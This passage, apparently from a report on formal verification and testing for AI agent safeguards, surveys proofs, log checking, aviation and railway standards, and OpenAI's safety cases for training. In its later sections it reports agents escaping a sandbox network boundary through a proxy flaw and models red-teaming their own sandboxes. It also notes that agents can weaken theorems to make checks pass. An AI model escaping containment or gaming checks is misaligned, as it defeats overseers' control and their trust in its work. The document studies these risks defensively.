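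The proofs still depend on other evidence in several places. The verification tools couldn't handle the largest function's original control flow, so the researchers verified a rewritten version. The theorem for each function assumes that any functions it calls meet their contracts, and doesn't show that the function ever finishes. The team checked the models with small-scale differential testing against real executions of the C code. None of this would have stopped the 2024 xz-utils backdoor, because the attackers planted it through the release and build machinery and didn't affect the decoder's memory safety.

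The second project comes from Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain. One part of Monad accepts transactions based on account balances that are a few blocks old, and another part executes them later. By then an account might be unable to pay its fees, which would halt the chain. The executing part therefore keeps a reserve of 10 units of Monad's currency in each account for fees, with some exceptions. In 2025 the engineers proved by hand, in Rocq, that the account can pay the fee for any accepted transaction when it runs. An AI agent later redid the proof for a changed design.

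Formal work on the design exposed two bugs in this mechanism. A third, in the code, came to light when it crashed one node on a test network. The engineers later checked whether AI models could find the same bugs by reading alone:

| Bug | Models reading the design or code | With a formal specification or proof |
|---|---|---|
| The design checked only the sender's balance, though a transaction can also drain other accounts | Claude Opus 4.8 missed it | People found it while writing the first proof by hand, in 2025 |
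| After a user raised the reserve, the first part accepted unpayable transactions for a while | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 found it; Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all found it |
| The code could use an outdated balance when transactions ran in parallel | Claude Opus 4.8 missed it in repeated trials | Claude Opus 4.8 found it when asked for a counterexample |

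The finished proof could not prevent the third bug, because it covered a model and the mistake was in the C++ code. The engineers fixed it before the main network started. They have since proved that the C++ function matches the model, but the other half of the mechanism, in Rust, is still unverified. The proof also assumes seven properties of the software that executes transactions.

The trials are few, and Category Labs doesn't rule out that earlier discussions of the first two bugs had reached the models' training data. The second row also suggests that newer models need less formal help. But the third bug was found without a finished proof. Claude first produced a bogus proof sketch from the formal specification, and found the fault only when the engineers asked it to search for a counterexample. A precise rule was decisive, as it was in the logic-bug study that Help Net Security described.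 Category Labs reports that agents often spend days trying to prove something false, yet find a counterexample at once when asked. For a company with little time, the best first step may be to write the specification and ask a model for a counterexample.

### Checking the log against a model

Differential testing compares the code with the model on generated inputs. Engineers can also compare them on the requests the system actually received, by replaying its log through the model. If the payment gate's log contains a payment of 1,000 followed by one of 2,147,483,000, the model rejects the second and the checker raises an alarm.

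*Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes a tool called PObserve, which takes logs from tests and live systems and checks afterwards whether a formal specification allows the recorded behaviour. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2025) checked logs from test runs of the software behind a Microsoft ledger service, and made the check a routine part of every change. This check and other uses of the formal model found six subtle bugs in the design and the code before they could affect production.

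A log check avoids the main weakness of test statistics because its inputs include whatever an attacker tried. It also examines the deployed system, so it would detect that the server was running last month's version if that version's decisions differed. But the alarm comes after the payment, so the check suits actions that someone can still reverse, or use with a second gate that holds large payments until the check has run.

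Concurrent requests make the comparison harder. If two payments of 100 arrive together when the total is 900, the log may not show which came first. The checker must then test whether any order explains the decisions. If the gate allowed both payments, no order does. Ten overlapping requests can have up to 3,628,800 orders, so engineers usually make the gate record the order in which it updated its total.

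A payment that bypassed the gate leaves no log entry to check. The company can catch such a payment by comparing the log with the bank's statement, which neither the agent nor the gate controls.

### Proofs that run again after every change

Engineers can rerun a proof after each change to the code, as they rerun a regression suite. *Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n* (Chudnov et al., 2018) describes tools that do this for AWS's implementation of the protocol that secures web connections, with little or no help from the developers. For the payment gate, one such proof replaces all the tests of the cap, including tests for faults that later changes might introduce.

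A failed regression test usually means that the program did something wrong. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the code may be wrong, the requirement may have changed, or the code may be correct but the tool can no longer find a proof. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes an example of the last case. Seven years earlier, Ochem, who works for the verification tool vendor AdaCore, had proved some code for copying memory safely. The code was still correct, but a newer version of the prover, with different search heuristics, failed to prove it. He estimated that the repair would take several days of focused work, put it off for years, and finally gave it to an AI agent.

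Proofs in Rocq can break for similar reasons. In the liblzma project, adding one condition to an invariant could regroup the remaining goals, so that the next steps of the script no longer matched them. Checking one liblzma file could also take hours and 20 GB of memory, although agents later made most of the files they worked on at least 30% faster to check. A team that changes its code twenty times a day can't wait hours for each proof check, but it can run the tests after every change, check the proof overnight, and release only versions that have passed both.

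AI agents reduce the work of making repairs, as the xv6 updates showed, but an agent told to make the check pass can weaken the theorem, just as it can delete a failing test. The liblzma rule guards against this, and a company can enforce it automatically by letting agents edit proof files but requiring a person to approve any change to a specification file.

### Who reviews a specification written by AI?

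In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) welcomes AI-written proofs because the checker rejects invalid ones. No similar check catches a wrong specification, and code may be easier to prove correct against a wrong specification than the right one. As proofs become easier to produce, Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing them to deciding what to prove.

Models are fairly good at writing specifications for small tasks. In an evaluation of Claude Code summarised by ScienceToStartup, its specifications were judged "arguably valid" for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark, and the benchmark's automatic scoring also accepted those for 81.3%. Some of the "arguably valid" specifications that the scoring did not accept may be correct in an unexpected form, and some may be subtly wrong. Even if each rule had only an independent 1.2% chance of being wrong, a company that needed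 24 rules, as many as Tether's policy has, would have about a 25% chance of getting at least one wrong.

One response is to derive specifications from something people already trust instead of writing them. OSS-Verify does this with fuzz harnesses. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes an earlier case, the translation of a textbook's 1,276 formal statements from Rocq into Lean. A program used each original statement to generate the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy, and models produced verified translations of 97% of the statements without help. This works only when a trustworthy original exists, and a new rule about what an agent may spend has none.

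Another response is to keep the specification short enough to read. Lim's team could review their harnesses with light inspection, but they left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, encryption libraries of the sort a payment gate uses to connect to its bank. Each has more than 2,000 functions, so a harness would be too large to review properly. Tools can make reading easier, such as the interactive visualiser in Anthropic's FlashProve for people checking its Lean statements by hand. A second language model can also comment on a specification, as in Lim's workflow, but it may make the same mistake as the model that wrote it.

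Careful reading also doesn't reveal every missing property. Category Labs proved that accepted transactions could always pay their fees, but an internal review later found that the system was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. The engineers had never specified that it should cancel only when necessary. Metz similarly argues in *Cyber Defence* that the designers of verified software can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

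The person who knows what the company wants from its payment gate is probably a finance manager who doesn't read Lean. An engineer can run the specification on concrete cases and show the manager the results in a table, like the test tables in a conformance suite. One row might show an agent opening ten sessions in a day and spending 1,000 in each, with the result "allow". A language model can propose hundreds of such cases, and the manager needs to object to only one to reveal that the limit should have been per day.

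## What do safety-critical industries accept in place of tests?

An aircraft maker has to convince a regulator that its evidence is good enough, while a company that builds a payment gate for its own agents can decide that for itself. Civil aviation has therefore had to write down how much testing is enough and when a proof can replace it. Railways, industrial plants and makers of security products have faced the same questions.

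### Testing by level of danger

RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write aviation standards, issued the current standard for airborne software, DO-178C, in 2011. Engineers first work out how badly a failure of each system could harm the aircraft and the people in it. LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing* describes five software levels, which determine the objectives a program has to meet.

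| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | statements, branches and MC/DC |
| B | hazardous | 69 | statements and branches |
| C | major | 62 | statements |
| D | minor | 26 | none |
| E | none on safety | 0 | none |

DO-178C requires evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and checked the software, because no test campaign could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Its software levels do not represent failure rates. Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, counts 43 of the standard's 71 objectives as verification.

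Engineers derive the tests from the requirements and only then measure coverage, which is the share of the code that the tests ran. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues) lists three reasons a piece of code may not have run: a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose in normal use. Writing a test merely to run that code would raise the coverage figure and hide a missing requirement or purposeless code.

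*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that nobody had attributed a death to wrongly implemented software requirements since the previous version of the standard appeared in 1992. Projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. This good safety record covers only errors in implementing the requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight control software acted on false readings from a single sensor, as its design allowed.

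### What must accompany a proof

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets engineers replace some tests with formal analysis. The analysis must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Engineers must also justify every assumption and check whether the formal statement is at least as strict as the ordinary-language requirement.

Code coverage doesn't apply to a proof, since a proof doesn't run the code. But somebody still has to look for the problems that unexecuted code would have revealed, so DO-333 substitutes four activities. For the payment gate, they would look like this:

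- **Cover each requirement.** Engineers prove the payment cap for all inputs, and check assumptions such as "only the gate changes the stored total".
- **Show that the requirements are complete.** They check that every possible input has a specified result. The amount is either zero or less, or positive and within the limit, or positive and over it. Each of the three cases must also state every output, including what the bank receives.
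- **Look for unintended data flow.** They show that the decision depends only on the total and the amount. A gate that also looked at the date would fail here.
- **Look for code that no requirement explains.** An example is a leftover debugging command that resets the total. People do this by review, because a tool precise enough to be usable would miss some of it, and DO-178C doesn't accept tools that miss things.

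The completeness check would have caught the gap in the gate's first specification, which had no rule for negative amounts. It would not catch a limit set per session when the company wanted one per day, because the specification would still give a result for every input, even though some results would be wrong. Moy and Ledinot accept that formal methods can't detect all missing requirements. Under the guidance that Brown and colleagues described in 2010, when it was still a draft, engineers who can't show completeness have to go back to tests and code coverage.

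### The tests that remain

Brown and colleagues expected testing to stay mandatory and to remain the main way of verifying the program loaded onto the aircraft. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues point out in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that tests on the real computer, or one very like it, also check the compiler's output, which a proof about the source code does not check.

Engineers who want credit for a source-level proof must therefore show that the proved property survives compilation. Because vetting the compiler itself takes too much work, they usually examine its output instead. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems describes an easier check for SPARK, a language in which each function has a contract stating what it requires and guarantees. Engineers compile the contracts into the program as run-time checks and run the integration tests, which exercise many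 functions together. If the compiler had broken a proved property, one of the checks would very probably fail. They then rerun the tests without the contracts and confirm that the outputs match.

Tests on the target hardware also show whether the surrounding devices behave as the proof assumed. For a few properties, though, analysis is better than any test, even on the finished program. Nobody can be sure that a set of test runs includes the slowest possible one, so Airbus calculates an upper bound on running time directly from the executable, and does the same for memory use.

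Proving something about the executable changes how engineers show that their checking was thorough, but not what the executable must satisfy, according to *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the standard's user group.

### Airbus and Dassault

Years before DO-333 existed, Airbus agreed with the certification authorities on a method for replacing some tests. Since 2002 its engineers have used unit proof in place of unit tests, and by 2013 unit proof covered parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military aircraft. During design, an engineer writes the requirement for each C function in logic. Once the function is written, a tool called Caveat tries to prove that it meets the requirement, using stand-ins for any other functions it calls.

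Airbus used unit proof to replace two laborious kinds of tests on single functions, those with ordinary inputs and those with abnormal ones. Unit proof didn't replace checks for run-time errors such as overflow. Airbus also kept testing how the parts work together, because engineers write the higher-level requirements in ordinary language and because those tests cover timing and hardware.

Souyris and colleagues describe a fault that unit proof can't find, in which one function is written with a wrong assumption about what another does. Suppose one function in the payment gate returns the amount already spent, and its caller treats that as the amount still available. Each function could still meet its own requirement. Airbus was working on proofs over groups of functions to catch such mistakes.

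Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because the tool reruns the proofs after each change. They give no figure for the saving and don't compare the faults each method missed. Engineers from Airbus, Dassault and a company that sells verification tools helped write the article.

In 2004 Dassault began trials of formal verification on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. The units analysed averaged 50,000 lines of C, generated automatically from a graphical model. The engineers wanted to know whether abnormal inputs could break any of a few hundred conditions inside the software, 90% of which require a number to stay within a range. One tool, which works out the range of values each variable can take, proved about 85% of the conditions, and theorem provers handled the rest. The first tool also checks for overflow, so a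 tool like it would expose the flaw in the 32-bit payment gate.

Setting up the analysis took an expert about a month. The manual method took a month for every release, so the analysis saved no time on the first release and roughly a month on each later one. But in these trials the analysis replaced a written argument based on human reasoning, not testing, which Dassault had judged would be costly and inconclusive for these internal conditions.

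### Paris Métro line 14

Railway engineers went further in the 1990s. Matra Transport used the B method to develop the safety-critical software for Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in October 1998 with no drivers. The software decides when a train may move and when it must brake. In the B method, engineers write an abstract model of what the system must do, then refine it in steps until it is detailed enough for a program to translate into ordinary code. Each step produces proof obligations, statements that must hold for the new version to respect the previous one.

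Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the B method, gave the figures in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006):

| Line 14's safety-critical software | |
|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 |
| Lines of Ada generated from them | 86,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 |
| Share that needed a person's help | 8.1% |
| Effort on those proofs | 7.1 person-months |

Matra ran no unit tests on this code, but it tested the whole system on simulators and on the line. Those tests could reveal a wrong requirement or a wrong assumption about the trains, which the proofs could not. To catch compiler errors and hardware faults, the trains used a coded processor, which attaches a check value to each piece of data. If an error or fault corrupts a calculation, the check value no longer matches and the system falls back to a safe state.

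Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre reported in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (2007) that nobody had found a bug in the metro line's proved software after the proofs were complete, either in later testing or in almost nine years of service, and that it was still at version 1.0. They work for a company that sells B tools, and Abrial had an obvious interest too, but a fault that forced a change to a busy metro line would have been hard to hide. This is the strongest case for dropping unit tests altogether. However, the metro software had advantages that control software for AI agents seldom has: a fixed set of trains and tracks, requirements that barely changed, and no passengers who could send it arbitrary inputs.

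### Security products and industrial plants

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating how secure products such as smart cards and operating systems are against attackers. Its seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, measure how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how many protections it has. Up to EAL5, the evidence consists of design documents, tests and attempted attacks. EAL6 adds a formal model of the security policy. EAL7 adds a formal specification and a formal high-level design, with a proof that the two correspond.

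IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, grades each technique at four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. Formal proof gets no recommendation at SIL 1, is "recommended" at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and is "highly recommended" at SIL 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to give reasons and get the assessor's agreement.

| Standard | Strictest level | Testing there | Proof there |
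|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Level A | required, including on the target computer | may replace some tests |
| Common Criteria | EAL7 | required, and evaluators rerun all the developer's tests | required for the design |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | highly recommended | highly recommended |

Only the Common Criteria require proof, and even EAL7 doesn't require one about the source code. The seL4 proof goes well beyond EAL7 by covering the source code. At EAL7 the developer would prove that the payment gate's design enforces the cap. That proof would use whole numbers of any size, so it would miss the 32-bit mistake in the code, which reviewers and testers would have to find.

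### Rules for AI systems

The EU's AI Act, Europe's aviation guidance on machine learning and OpenAI's guidelines for training runs all do without a requirement for proof.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities. Other articles require automatic logs and a way for a person to halt the system, such as a stop button. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer sets in advance. Such a threshold is much better suited to a model's error rate than to a gate that an attacker is trying to get past.

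The duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect in late 2026, and they apply only to listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to AI in certain regulated products. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices would probably fall outside them. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting the detailed technical standards. Companies will be able to show compliance in other ways under EU law, so even a standard that recommended proof could not make it a legal duty. An international standard from 2023, ISO/IEC 24029-2, describes how to use formal methods to assess neural networks, but it does not cover the software around them.

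EASA, the European aviation regulator, published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper focuses on evidence about training data and the conditions in which a model will operate, and treats formal methods as one possible way to check robustness. Conventional software around the model stays under DO-178C.

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor watches a complex function that nobody can fully verify and switches to a safe backup if the function goes outside set limits. Engineers verify the monitor strictly and need less evidence about the function. A gate around a language model works the same way. If aviation's rules applied to agents, a gate whose failure could be catastrophic would count as Level A software, and its makers would have to meet all 71 objectives for that level however well the model behaved.

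### Safety cases before training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which can combine tests, proofs and operating experience as long as each piece of evidence supports a stated claim.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

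That is a fair reason for caution about the model. It doesn't apply to the sandbox, the log or the stop mechanism, which are ordinary software and could meet the standards that ordinary software meets elsewhere. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the guidelines recommend for them:

- Developers should let versions of the model from the current training run attack the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and every service the model could touch.
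- They should keep records of what agents did in storage that can be written only once.
- They should monitor agents live, and an urgent alert should reach a person on call and be able to pause the run automatically.

OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a colleague writes a dissenting report on each safety case, each senior reviewer can veto the run, and auditors get enough access to check the argument. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new vulnerability, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

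By November the company was using safety cases, and it no longer relies on sandboxing alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes that run inside virtual machines on a network cut off from the internet, and teams of its strongest models that continuously try to get out. Like Anderson's tiger teams, these models can find holes but can't show that none remain, and a model still in training may soon be more capable than the version that attacked its sandbox last week.

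Parts of such a safety case could use stronger evidence with modest effort. The rule that an unanswered alert pauses the run is simple enough to prove correct or check with the W-method, although engineers would still have to test on the real cluster that the pause command stops every process. OpenAI's published guidelines leave the choice of evidence to the people who write the safety case.

OpenAI's leaders have since suggested extending the idea to the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they proposed shared standards that would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a capability threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this.

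### Grading sandboxes

No official standard grades the sandbox around an agent. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, reviews the best-known security frameworks for AI. Some list threats, and others cover how an organisation manages risk. RAND, a research institute, has five security levels, but they concern the theft of a model's weights. None of these frameworks scores sandboxes so that buyers can compare them.

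The closest thing to a grade is a scheme that the developer georgebuilds set out in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* in March 2026. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, from the isolation of running code up to logging, and scores each from 0 to 4. A score of 1 means the agent's program can ignore the control, 2 means software enforces it, 3 means the kernel enforces it, and 4 means the thing to be protected isn't there to attack.

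A product counts as protected against data theft if its controls on files, network access and credentials all score at least 2. E2B, a cloud sandbox, scores 4, 2 and 1, and fails because the agent can read the secret keys. Adding Warden, another product, raises the credentials score to 2, so the combination passes.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that a score of 2 is a low bar. The TechRadar article estimates that the network boundary around OpenAI's agents would have scored a 2, and the agents got through it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the proxy. The rule for combining products is also generous, because it takes the higher score at each layer. That is right only if every action passes through both products and neither weakens the other.

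The scores also reflect the kind of mechanism, not the evidence that it works. A small virtual machine scores 4 for isolation, while separation enforced by a kernel scores 3. Read literally, the scale would rank a virtual machine on the unproved Linux kernel above programs separated by the formally verified seL4 kernel. A column grading the evidence as "documented", "tested" or "proved" would fix this.

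The taxonomy is at version 1.0, pending review by its users, and covers 26 products. According to the TechRadar article, it lacks scores for stopping an agent after containment fails and for how quickly a person hears about an escape, and nearly all its existing scores come from reading documentation. The project includes a probe that anyone can run against a real sandbox to check the scores.
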